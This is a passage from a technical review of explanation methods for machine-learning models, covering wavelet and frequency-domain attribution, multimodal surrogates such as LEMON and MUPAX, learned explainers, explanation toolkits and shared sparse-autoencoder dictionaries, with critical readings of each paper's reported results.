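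$$\gamma(z)=\left|\frac{\partial f_c\big(\mathcal W^{-1}(z)\big)}{\partial z}\right|$$

Computing the gradients takes one backward pass, but they can fluctuate sharply. One version of WAM therefore averages them over noisy copies of the input, a technique called SmoothGrad. The other applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients. Finally, WAM arranges the scores by place and scale. Adding them up at each place gives an ordinary heatmap, and adding them up at each scale shows whether the model relied on fine or coarse structure.

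In one example, a model failed to recognise a solar panel in a new aerial photograph of a roof it had classified correctly before. Each pixel covered 20 centimetres, so the finest scale captured details of 20 to 40 centimetres. The scores suggested that the model had relied on noise at that scale, which was missing from the cleaner new image. A pixel heatmap would have shown only which parts of the image affected the prediction.

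Kasmi and colleagues also averaged the scale scores over 1,000 photographs for several versions of the network ResNet. The versions trained to resist deliberately altered images relied more on coarse scales than the ordinary version, which agrees with earlier research. But a high score for coarse scales doesn't by itself show what a network has learned, because the network still favoured coarse scales when the researchers replaced its trained weights with random ones.

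### How well does WAM do?

The main tests used 400 recordings of everyday sounds from ESC-50, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 298 three-dimensional scans from AdrenalMNIST3D. Each cell below gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Method | Audio | Images | Volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.220 / 0.154 | 0.148 / 0.140 | 0.751 / 0.742 |
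| Integrated Gradients | 0.267 / 0.047 | 0.113 / 0.113 | 0.666 / 0.743 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.251 / 0.067 | 0.129 / 0.119 | 0.680 / 0.731 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.274 / 0.201 | 0.364 / 0.303 | 0.689 / 0.744 |
| WAM, noisy copies | 0.449 / 0.252 | 0.447 / 0.097 | 0.718 / 0.648 |
| WAM, Integrated Gradients | 0.436 / 0.260 | 0.419 / 0.049 | 0.719 / 0.621 |

The paper's main table swaps WAM's two insertion scores for images. The values here come from its more detailed results.

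WAM did best on images, and it still led on all four networks when Kasmi and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. On volumes, its rank by the same measure depended on the network and dataset. A version of WAM came first in four of seven tests, but every version came last on AdrenalMNIST3D with a ResNet.

On audio, WAM had the best insertion scores but the worst deletion scores, although the paper describes it as performing as well as other methods on deletion. Results were similarly split on a second dataset, of city sounds. Keeping only the parts that WAM selected preserved the predicted class in about 88% of recordings, compared with none for Integrated Gradients. But WAM scored worse on insertion minus deletion, at −0.08 compared with 0.15 for Integrated Gradients. WAM seems good at finding parts of a sound that are sufficient for a prediction, but worse at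 finding parts that are necessary for it.

WAM's large lead on images may also be partly because it ranks wavelet coefficients, while the other methods rank pixels or regions. A small share of the wavelet coefficients can reproduce most of a photograph, while the same share of pixels leaves scattered dots. An insertion test therefore favours wavelets even if both rankings are equally good. WAM did not lead on another measure, the correlation between the scores of removed features and the fall in output. Its two versions averaged 0.213 and 0.171 over the four image networks, against 0.228 for Integrated Gradients.

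### Cross-domain Integrated Gradients

Unlike WAM, which fixes the type of transform, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients lets the user choose any differentiable transform $T$ with a differentiable inverse. Kechris and colleagues published the method at the same conference in 2026. It converts the input and the baseline into coefficients $z=T(x)$ and $\hat z=T(\hat x)$, follows a straight line from $\hat z$ to $z$, and converts each point on the line back into a signal to feed to the model.

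Standard Integrated Gradients accepts only real numbers, but Fourier coefficients are complex. Kechris and colleagues write each one as $z_k=p_k+jq_k$, treat $p_k$ and $q_k$ as two ordinary inputs, and add their scores. With $g=f\circ T^{-1}$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k=\int_0^1\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}(p_k-\hat p_k)+\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k}(q_k-\hat q_k)\right]dt=2\int_0^1\mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}(z_k-\hat z_k)\right]dt$$

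The scores still add up to $f(x)-f(\hat x)$. Kechris and colleagues also prove path independence, meaning that this total is the same along any path between the two points, although the individual scores can change with the path.

For a real-valued wavelet transform, the formula is the same as WAM's version of Integrated Gradients. Kasmi and colleagues suggest that completeness requires a smooth wavelet, which would exclude Haar. That restriction seems unnecessary, because the inverse transform adds up patterns, as in the balance example, so it is differentiable whatever their shape.

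A straight line between two signals stays straight under any linear transform, such as a Fourier or wavelet transform. The model therefore receives the same inputs as in standard Integrated Gradients, and the only change is how the total attribution is divided among the coordinates. Kechris and colleagues show that their Fourier scores match those from the virtual inspection layer of Vielhaben and colleagues. A linear change of coordinates can make an explanation easier to read, but it can't correct misleading gradients.

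In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this limit. They trained two networks to detect four frequencies, one on nearly clean signals and the other on noisy ones. Both were 100% accurate on clean test signals. Integrated Gradients, applied to frequencies, put 99.1% of the relevant frequencies at the top of its ranking for the first network but only 52.4% for the second. FreqRISE, which masks random sets of frequencies and averages the outputs, put 100% of them at the top for both networks. It used 3,000 masked inputs per explanation and gave small scores to irrelevant frequencies.

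### Heartbeats, seizures and forecasts

Kechris and colleagues tried their method on three tasks, with a different transform for each. In the first task, a model estimates heart rate from a wristband's light sensor, whose signal mixes the pulse with interference from movement. In one example, the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the highest scores fell on the heart rate and on twice that frequency, where a pulse signal also has energy. In another, the estimate was off by 27 beats per minute, and the scores fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

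They then deleted the top 3% of features and averaged the change in the estimate over 15 people. Deleting the top frequencies changed it by 66 beats per minute, and deleting the top time points changed it by 10. This comparison has the same weakness as the image tests, since a pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over all time points. The ranking clearly helped within the frequency domain, though, because deleting random frequencies changed the estimate by only 9 beats per minute.

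The second model detects epileptic seizures from electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle movement and electrical noise. Kechris and colleagues separated the mixture with independent component analysis, a method for finding sources that vary independently. In their example, the component with most of the seizure activity got the highest score. Across recordings, keeping only the top-scoring component changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random component.

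For the third, they split an artificial series into a trend and a seasonal pattern, and explained forecasts by TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. At a distant point, the amount the method attributed to the trend was off by 21% from the true trend, while the seasonal amount was off by 5%. They conclude that TimesFM gives the trend too little weight. This is a useful hypothesis for a developer, but splitting the series into any other two parts that add up to it would produce different scores.

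### Who chooses the coordinates?

Frequencies are the wrong choice for explaining some models. Suppose a model returns the height of a single click at a known moment in a recording of 1,000 samples. Time-point scores give all the credit to that moment. A click contains every frequency equally, so frequency scores divide the credit into 1,000 equal parts. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen domain can produce tidy but misleading scores.

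No domain is best on every benchmark. Kechris and colleagues compared their method with TIMING on CPD, which adds up the effects of successive removals, with higher scores being better. The *cepstrum* is the inverse Fourier transform of the logarithm of a signal's Fourier transform.

| Dataset | Time points (TIMING) | Fourier | Cepstrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | 0.463 | 0.207 | 1.183 |
| Boiler | 1.259 | 1.233 | 1.246 |
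| Epilepsy | 0.057 | 0.141 | 0.795 |
| Wafer | 0.674 | 0.772 | 0.244 |
| Freezer | 0.409 | 0.252 | 0.646 |

These numbers aren't enough to decide which domain to use. Changing one cepstral coefficient alters the whole signal, so a high score may partly reflect a more disruptive kind of removal. Vielhaben and colleagues also compared domains by removing and adding features, and they similarly warn that these changes create unrealistic inputs and that the effect may differ between domains. They therefore relied on the first part of each test, where they expected the fewest artefacts.

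Even within one domain, a higher score on these tests can fail to indicate a better explanation. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* introduces XACT, which learns a mask over Fourier or wavelet coefficients. In a test based on telephone keypad tones, where each key combines two frequencies, 97% of XACT's two highest-scoring coefficients were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE. On sleep recordings, FreqRISE had much better insertion scores. But restoring its top-ranked coefficients raised the average probability of the correct class to 0.95, while the model classified only 80% of complete recordings correctly. The paper advises caution with such scores.

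Other methods make the choice less restrictive. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) scores bands of frequencies instead of single ones. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) lets users apply existing perturbation methods in a representation with both time and frequency. *MIX* combines several Haar views of the same series. Users of these methods still have to decide which kinds of structure to look for.

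### Text, tables and the baseline

Kasmi and colleagues acknowledge that the wavelet transform doesn't apply to text. One could transform the vectors that represent the words, but removing some coefficients and then inverting the transform would usually produce vectors that match no words. Their method doesn't cover point clouds either, because the points don't lie on a regular grid.

A wavelet transform depends on the order of its inputs, but the columns of a table have no natural order. On the loan table, the Haar transform might average income with debt, and a different column order would pair income with something else. Other invertible transforms don't depend on the order, but they also mix the columns. A refused applicant can do little with a score for "0.7 times debt minus 0.7 times income". So the bank could use wavelets for the transactions and the scanned payslip, but it would need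 another method for the letter and the table.

A method that needs a baseline still needs one after a transform, but the transform makes new baselines available. In the balance example, a baseline of (6, 6, 6, 6) keeps the average and removes all change over time. Kechris and colleagues similarly suggest filtering selected components out of the input. They used a zero signal in their experiments and argue that any suitable baseline carries over to the new coordinates automatically. That works for the Fourier transform, where a zero signal has coefficients of zero. But a zero signal has no cepstrum, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and a cepstrum of all zeros corresponds to a click.

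The baseline can also determine whether a model appears to have a fault. Vielhaben and colleagues found that, in a heartbeat classifier, the signal's average level (its zero-frequency component) scored highest of all frequencies for 44% of the test samples. Cardiologists don't use this level to classify heartbeats, so the researchers concluded that the model relied on a shortcut. Their scores implicitly use a baseline of zero. If the baseline were instead flat at the heartbeat's own average, Integrated Gradients would give the average level a score of exactly zero, even if the model relied on it.

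## Can one black-box or learned explainer handle every input type?

Wavelets suit only part of the bank's loan application, but LIME can be used on every part. It needs only units that software can switch on and off, and in the application these are words in the letter, patches of the payslip, months of transactions and columns of the table. Two recent methods, LEMON and MUPAX, build on this idea to explain different kinds of data with one procedure. DeepFaith instead trains a neural network to produce explanations. Software toolkits offer many methods side by side or choose among them.

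### How LEMON works

LIME can already score words and patches in one list, but the list doesn't show how much the letter mattered compared with the payslip. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, built both levels into a single surrogate model. Their method has five steps:

1. Split each modality into units and choose a baseline to stand in for hidden ones. The user supplies both rules.
2. Draw a random string $z$ of ones and zeros, with one entry for every unit of every modality, and hide the units marked 0.
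3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output $y$.
4. Give this sample a weight $\pi$, which is larger the closer the altered input is to the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ samples, then fit one linear model to all of them.

Suppose the letter has 40 words, the payslip 10 patches and the table 5 columns, and a mask hides 4 words, 4 patches and 1 column. A plain count of hidden units would depend mostly on the letter, which has the most units. LEMON instead takes the hidden share $d_m$ of each modality, here 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. It divides each share by the interquartile range of that share across all samples, then averages over the $M$ modalities:

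$$D(z)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{d_m(z)}{\mathrm{IQR}(d_m)},\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the median distance. The surrogate predicts the output as $\beta_0+z^\top\beta$, where $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of unit $j$. LEMON chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\big(y_i-\beta_0-z_i^\top\beta\big)^2+\lambda\Big[\rho\sum_{j}|\beta_j|+(1-\rho)\sum_{m}\tau_m G_m\Big],\qquad G_m=\sqrt{\sum_{j\in m}\beta_j^2}$$

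The first term is the weighted error. Inside the brackets, the sum of the absolute coefficients is a penalty that sets the coefficients of unimportant units to zero. The other penalty, the *group lasso*, can set all of a modality's coefficients to zero. It uses $G_m$, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients in modality $m$. The number $\tau_m$ corrects for modalities with many units or units that rarely change, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and $\rho$ divides that strength between them.

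This gives each unit a score $|\beta_j|$ and each modality a score $G_m$. For their medical test, Qin and colleagues instead measured a modality's share by adding up its absolute coefficients. The two measures can disagree. If 100 patches each have a coefficient of 0.1 and a single word has a coefficient of 1, image and text tie on $G_m$, but the image gets 91% when absolute coefficients are summed.

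### Tests on questions about pictures

Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with MM-SHAP and with DIME, an earlier extension of LIME that separates each modality's own contribution from interactions between modalities. They tested the methods on visual question answering with two models, CLIP and LXMERT. Each cell gives the result for CLIP, then LXMERT. The deletion score here measures how far the output drops, so higher is better.

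| Method | Deletion score | Rank agreement between repeated runs | Reported model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 1.28 / 1.41 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 180,857 / 263,610 | 61.3 / 42.6 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 96,030 / 103,622 | 9.8 / 30.7 |
| LEMON | 1.10 / 1.37 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 2,714 / 5,126 | 7.5 / 20.6 |

LEMON came close to DIME on deletion and beat MM-SHAP, though its scores varied more between runs than MM-SHAP's. The paper's headline figure of 35 to 67 times fewer model calls comes from CLIP alone, and the same calculation for LXMERT gives 20 to 51. The claimed speedup of 2 to 8 times is relative to DIME, while LEMON was 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than MM-SHAP.

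The reported call counts may also be running totals rather than calls per explanation. LEMON used 800 masks per explanation, yet its reported averages are 2,714 calls for CLIP and 5,126 for LXMERT. For all three methods and both models, the standard deviation is about 57% of the mean, as expected from a counter that is not reset between examples. If the counts are running totals over 200 examples, which fits the figures closely, LEMON made 27 calls per explanation for CLIP and 51 for LXMERT. Counts that low make sense only if each call handles a whole batch of masked inputs. The LXMERT test used batches of 32, so 800 masks would fill 25 batches.

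On the same reading, MM-SHAP made roughly 960 and 1,030 calls per explanation. If each call handled a single input, LEMON's 800 masks would be only a modest reduction, which would fit the similar running times. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give MM-SHAP's batch sizes, so running time is the safer guide to how much computation LEMON needs.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the group structure explains the good balance of cost and quality. But they set $\rho$ to 0.9 in both tests, which put most of the penalty on individual units, and they don't report results without the group term.

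### Tests on chest X-rays

The medical test used CaMCheX, a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, a clinical note and vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. Radiologists had drawn ellipses around the abnormalities. Qin and colleagues kept only findings that the model predicted with at least 70% probability and that a radiologist had marked with high certainty, which left 24 cases.

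On average, the X-ray received 68% of the surrogate's weight, the note 26% and the vital signs 6%. LEMON's eight highest-scoring image regions covered a median of 97% of the marked area, but only 41% of their weight fell inside it. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of the eight regions overlapped an ellipse by a tenth of its own area, which is an easy test. Results were best for enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs, and weaker for collapsed lung tissue, where only 24% of the weight fell inside the ellipse.

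The test included no other explanation method, and it assumes that the model uses the same parts of the image as a radiologist would. One case shows why that assumption can fail. The model gave a 98% probability of edema (excess fluid), and LEMON gave the word "edema" in the clinical note a coefficient of 29.66, while the next word got 0.18. If the explanation is right, the model's prediction mostly repeated a suspicion already written in the note. A heatmap of the X-ray alone would not have shown this, so the joint explanation is useful here even though the ellipses can't confirm it.

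### What a linear surrogate leaves out

LEMON puts the payslip and the letter in one surrogate, but it adds up their effects. The forged-application models show the drawback. The table gives the best linear fit to each model, with all masks weighted equally and no penalty. The true output for an application with both cues is 1.

| | Joint model | Additive model | Either-cue model |
|---|---|---|---|
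| Score for each cue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate's output with both cues | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Share of variation explained | 67% | 100% | 67% |

The scores are the same for all three models. The result is even worse for a model that responds to exactly one cue, because both cues score zero. Equal weights are also realistic when there are many units. If each unit has an even chance of being hidden, almost every mask hides about half of each modality. Almost all the distances are then close to the median, so LEMON's weights barely differ.

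A much narrower neighbourhood would change the scores to 1 and 1 for the joint model and 0 and 0 for the either-cue model. The joint model would then look the same as an additive model that adds 1 for each cue. For the either-cue model, the scores would suggest to the applicant that neither cue mattered, although the two together are the reason for the flag.

An auditor could tell from the poor fit, with 67% of the variation explained, that the scores omit something, but not which pair is interacting. LEMON already calculates this share in an optional step that tunes its weights. Adding a coefficient for every pair would identify the interacting one, but 49 patches and eight words form 392 cross-modal pairs, about half the number of masks LEMON draws. Qin and colleagues describe their explanations as first-order and treat interaction methods such as MultiSHAP as complementary.

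### What MUPAX's theorem guarantees

Dentamaro, Franchini and colleagues (2025) designed *MUPAX* to work in any number of dimensions and to come with a proof of convergence. MUPAX divides the input into blocks and sets random selections of blocks to zero. It then runs the model on each masked copy and measures the error $\mu$ against the correct answer. It keeps the copies with the lowest errors, by default about a fifth of the total, and averages them with weights of $1/(\mu+1)$ to produce the explanation.

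Their theorem states that, as the number of kept copies grows, the value at each position $a$ approaches

$$\chi(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mu+1}\,\middle|\,a\text{ visible}\right]\times P(a\text{ visible})\times X(a)$$

where $X(a)$ is the input's original value at $a$, and the expectation and probability refer to the kept copies. The proof applies the strong law of large numbers, which says that an average of independent samples approaches its expected value. It is correct, and the same law would give a similar guarantee for many methods that average over random masks.

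The theorem doesn't show that the limit is a good explanation. Suppose one block of a photograph is essential to the prediction and has a brightness of 0.4, while another is irrelevant and has a brightness of 1. Every kept copy includes the essential block, but only half include the irrelevant one. The average weight $w$ is the same for both, so the essential block gets $w\times1\times0.4=0.4w$ and the irrelevant one gets $w\times0.5\times1=0.5w$. More samples make this wrong ranking more certain. A black block always gets zero, like the gap in the handwritten "4".

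Two runs with different random masks will give different maps, so the method is not deterministic, although Dentamaro and colleagues describe it that way. Convergence fixes only the map that the method approaches as the number of masks grows. For lung scans, they used 200 masks and blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 points. About 40 masked copies would survive the selection, while a scan at its original resolution has roughly 20,000 blocks. An irrelevant block should appear in 20 of the 40 copies on average, but well over 100 such blocks would appear in 28 or more by chance.

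The limit also depends on the user's settings. On photographs of cats and dogs, the masked images gave an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.95 at the standard settings. Doubling the width of the blocks lowered it to 0.86, and a looser threshold for keeping copies lowered it to 0.71. Cutting the number of masks from 2,000 to 500 lowered it only to 0.94. Block width and the threshold, which the theorem takes as given, affected the score far more than the sample size, which the theorem covers.

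### Accuracy that improves after masking

Dentamaro and colleagues tested MUPAX on music, photographs, lung scans and X-rays of the skull. The classifiers became more accurate when they saw only the parts that MUPAX selected:

| Task | Complete input | After MUPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Music genre (F1) | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Cat or dog (F1) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| COVID-19 in lung scans (F1) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Anatomical landmarks (error in pixels, lower is better) | 13.8 | 9.3 |

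The MUPAX paper interprets the gains as a sign that the method removes noise. A simpler explanation is that MUPAX, by the paper's definition, selects masks for low error against the correct answer, so it uses information that the classifier doesn't have. That can raise accuracy even if the hidden regions contain no noise. LIME and Grad-CAM normally explain the class that the model predicted, so the comparison with them isn't equal. A hospital couldn't get the same gain on a new scan, because it doesn't yet know the diagnosis.

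Using correct answers also changes what MUPAX explains. If the bank's model wrongly refuses an applicant, MUPAX would look for the parts of the application that lead the model towards approval, but the applicant wants to know which parts led to the refusal. Replacing the correct answer with the model's own prediction would fix this, and the theorem would still hold.

The range of data is narrower than "any problem" suggests. The music test used spectrograms, so the model was an image network, and none of the tests involved text or tables. The theorem assumes that no input value is negative, which rules out many time series and the numerical vectors that represent words. The LATEC benchmark had already run LIME on three-dimensional volumes, although the paper states that LIME and SHAP can't handle them.

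### Training a network to explain

LEMON and MUPAX compute each explanation from scratch. A *learned explainer* is a neural network that is trained in advance on many examples and then produces scores for a new input in one pass. *DeepFaith* trains such networks for images, text and tables.

The training material comes from existing methods. For each example, DeepFaith runs up to 14 of them, such as Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, and removes near-duplicates among their outputs. It then scores the remaining explanations on ten faithfulness metrics and discards any that falls into roughly the worst 13% to 22% on any one of them. The explainer $\phi$ learns from the survivors by minimising

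$$\alpha\big(1-\tau[\phi(x),s]\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\tau\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i(x),\ \Delta_I(x)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a surviving explanation and $\tau$ is a correlation or similarity. The first term rewards the network for imitating $s$. In the second term, $I$ is a set of units, $\Delta_I(x)$ is the change in the model's output when those units are removed, and the correlation is computed over many such sets. Training starts with $\alpha$ close to 1, so that the network learns to imitate first, and then gradually shifts weight to the second term.

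Both parts are necessary. On ImageNet photographs, deletion scores for the vision transformer DeiT (lower is better) were 0.185 with imitation alone, 0.380 with the correlation alone and 0.127 with both. The finished explainer took 3 milliseconds for one of these photographs, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients and 121 for LIME, but the researchers first had to generate and score explanations for 20,000 photographs.

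### DeepFaith's tests use its training metrics

The 12 tasks combine two image datasets with three networks each, two text datasets with two networks each, and two tabular datasets with one network each. A method's score on each task is its average rank across ten metrics. DeepFaith had the best score on ten tasks and tied for best on the other two, which both involved sorting news articles.

The same ten metrics were also used to filter the training explanations, and one of them, faithfulness correlation, is in effect the second part of the training objective. The test examples were new, so the network had learned something that carries over to unseen inputs. But the comparison shows that training for these metrics improves scores on them. The comparison would be more convincing with a metric that played no part in training, or with models whose true reasoning is known in advance.

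The average ranks also count some properties more than once. The deletion, region perturbation and IROF metrics all remove units from the highest score down. For DeiT on retina scans, DeepFaith's deletion score was 0.356, while region perturbation and IROF gave 0.643 and 0.638, almost one minus the deletion score. On that task, DeepFaith led on only one of the ten metrics, insertion. It had the best average rank because its results were more consistent than those of the other methods. That consistency may be what a user wants, but it isn't the "optimal" faithfulness in the paper's theory.

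LIME and Kernel SHAP were also at a disadvantage because they got only ten masked inputs per explanation, far too few for a photograph that DeepFaith divides into 196 patches. The appendix prints identical detailed results for two image tasks, so readers can't check one of the 12 rankings in full.

According to DeepFaith's theory, one set of scores can be best on all ten metrics at once. The proof assumes that a mapping with the best possible correlations exists. It also requires that any set of units can be given a lower total score than another whenever removing it has a smaller effect. This fails for the forgery model that responds only when exactly one of the two cues is present. If an application contains both, removing either cue changes the output from 0 to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0. The pair should therefore have a lower total than either cue alone, which is impossible because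 DeepFaith's scores can't be negative.

A learned explainer is also specific to one model. DeepFaith needed a separate network for each of the 12 tasks, so only the training recipe generalises. If the bank updates its loan model, it has to train a new explainer. The old one computes its scores without running the loan model, so it would keep producing plausible scores for a model no longer in use.

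Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, warn that explainers trained on other methods' outputs may adopt those methods' biases. Their own explainer for images, AHA, instead trains directly on the deletion and insertion metrics. Both metrics require sorting the pixels by score, and sorting has no useful derivative, so AHA replaces it with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can partly occupy several ranks. During training, AHA ranks grid regions instead of single pixels and keeps changing the grid, partly to prevent pixel-level shortcuts. Shortcuts are a risk when training on any metric, because a network can learn to raise the score in ways that have little to do with explaining the model.

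### A common interface or a common method?

Toolkits are a more modest approach. Salesforce's *OmniXAI* software library covers tables, images, text, time series and combinations of images and text. Users create an explainer with similar commands for each data type, list the methods they want and compare the results in one dashboard, but each data type has its own set of methods. In the library's examples, the table explainer runs LIME and SHAP, the image explainer runs LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and the time-series explainer runs SHAP.

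A common interface makes methods easier to run, but it doesn't make their scores comparable. The bank could use OmniXAI to get SHAP scores for the table and Integrated Gradients scores for the letter. It still couldn't tell from these scores whether the table or the letter mattered more, because the two methods may explain different models and use different baselines. LEMON's scores for the table and the letter can at least be compared, because they come from one fit.

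| System | Same for every data type | Changes with the data or model |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | Joint masks, weights and linear fit | Units and baselines |
| MUPAX | Random masks, selection and averaging | Block size and error measure |
| DeepFaith | Training recipe | Units, teacher methods and the trained explainer |
| OmniXAI | Commands and dashboard | The explanation methods |
| PnPXAI | Procedure for choosing and tuning methods | The explanation methods and their settings |

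OmniXAI leaves the choice of method to the user. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) automates much of that choice. It inspects the model for its layer types, then looks up which methods suit those layers and the data type. The lookup leaves LIME and Kernel SHAP for a decision tree on a table, and adds Grad-CAM and many gradient methods for a convolutional image network. PnPXAI then tries different settings for each method and keeps the settings that score best on a faithfulness metric.

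The lookup mostly shows whether a method can run. It has one entry for all transformers and lists Attention Rollout as suitable for them, but Nishankar and colleagues could run their two attention methods on only one of seven vision transformers. The lookup can also leave out methods that work. It doesn't list Integrated Gradients for tables, yet Kim and colleagues themselves used that method to explain predictions of kidney injury from a table of 79 patient features.

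Tuning seems more valuable. PnPXAI recommended 14 methods for a network that detects liver tumours in abdominal scans. Tuning increased the overlap between most of the heatmaps and the liver, even though the software tuned for faithfulness, not overlap. LIME and Kernel SHAP improved most, apparently because tuning divided the image into better patches. The choice of units therefore mattered a great deal even within one data type. The test counted the whole liver as correct, so it can't show whether the network had found the tumour.

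### Who sets the target?

Automatic selection still requires someone to define a good explanation. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) makes that decision explicit. The tool searches 11 methods and their settings for a way to explain models that match social-media posts with fact-checked claims. Users set one weight for faithfulness and another for plausibility, which the tool measures by comparing explanations with the words that human annotators marked. The tests used 512 pairs of posts and claims.

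With equal weights, the tool recommended Occlusion:

| Measure | Occlusion | Saliency | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.627 |
| Faithfulness | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| Average of the two | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.797 |

Occlusion leads only because of its plausibility score. Gradient SHAP would overtake it if faithfulness had more than about 92% of the total weight. An auditor who wants to know what the model relied on might choose such a weight, and would then get a different recommendation for the same model. However, the two methods' faithfulness scores differ by only 0.004, which gives little reason to prefer either.

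Kim and colleagues surveyed 31 developers and researchers, who rated automatic recommendations highest of PnPXAI's four main features, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. Of the 27 who had used explanation methods before, 48% said the methods were hard to find and apply, and 70% said the explanations were hard to trust. Automation directly helps users find and apply methods, but it can make the explanations harder to trust if users see only the selected heatmap and not the choices behind it.

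Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, grouped under five headings: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the altered inputs that count as nearby, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Not every heading applies to every method. A toolkit has to make the choices that do apply before it can calculate anything, so it could print them beside each heatmap with almost no extra work.

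## Can different models be explained in shared concepts or in words?

The bank can explain its payslip model with a heatmap and its letter model with word scores, but these don't show whether both models respond to the same thing, such as an implausible salary. Comparing the models would take a common vocabulary. Researchers have tried both building one from models' internal activations and using ordinary language.

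### One dictionary for several vision models

As an input passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the whole list $a$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(a-b)\big),\qquad \hat a=\sum_j z_j d_j$$

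The encoder $W$ scores every feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Feature $j$ stands for the direction $d_j$ in activation space. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions until the reconstruction $\hat a$ is close to $a$. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Two autoencoders trained on two models produce two unrelated dictionaries, so feature 279 might mean "cat" in one and "brickwork" in the other. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single dictionary for several models. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions $D$, but the features have the same numbering throughout. At every training step, the software picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations as $Z^{(i)}$, and tries to reconstruct the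 activations $A^{(m)}$ of all $M$ models from that code:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|A^{(m)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(m)}\big\|$$

The method favours features that help to reconstruct the activations of several models. The researchers used three vision models: DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and ViT, trained on labelled photographs. The 6,144 features included ones for colours, bolts and the open jaws of animals. Some features, such as those for lines that converge in the distance, were active almost only in DINOv2.

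More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily for the same parts of the same images. On average, when a feature was active in one model, it was active in all three only 27% to 34% of the time, depending on the model.

Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most important features are the most widely shared, with a correlation of 0.89 among features that were often active in all three models at the same time. Part of this correlation follows from how they measure importance, which is by a feature's average contribution to the reconstruction. A feature that is active more often tends to have both a larger average contribution and more chances to be active in several models at once. Because the measure concerns reconstruction, it also can't show whether a feature affected any prediction.

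Between 23% and 38% of the shared features had a close match in a dictionary trained on one of the models alone. The researchers take the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But some of the unmatched features could be compromises that reconstruct three models passably without describing any of them well.

### How SPARC makes models use the same features

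In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) extended the idea to text and required all models to use the same features for the same example. Their main experiment used three sources of activations, which they call streams: DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which both processed a photograph, and CLIP's text encoder, which processed the photograph's caption.

Each stream $s$ has its own encoder, which turns activations $x^s$ into scores $h^s$ for 8,192 features. SPARC adds the scores of all streams and chooses the 64 features with the highest totals:

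$$h^s=W^s(x^s-b^s)+c^s,\qquad I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s\Big),\qquad z^s_j=\begin{cases}\max(0,h^s_j)&\text{if } j\in I\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a dictionary for payslips and letters had three features and SPARC could keep two:

| | Salary | Signature | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Text score | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Selecting by the totals gives salary and signature for both streams. The image encoder alone would have given salary and logo, so the image stream loses logo, its second-strongest feature.

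Choosing the same features doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing in each stream. The training loss therefore has a second part, which uses the code from one stream to reconstruct another:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_s E\big(x^s,D_s(z^s)\big)+\lambda\sum_{s\neq t}E\big(x^t,D_t(z^s)\big)$$

Here $D_s$ is the decoder for stream $s$, $E$ is a normalised squared error, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the full method. With the activations already saved, training on 1.7 million images took under 25 minutes on one GPU.

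An attribution method can then treat a shared feature as the output to explain. For a picture of a cat and its caption, the gradients of feature 279 highlighted the cat in the image and the word "cat" in the text.

### How much of the alignment is built in?

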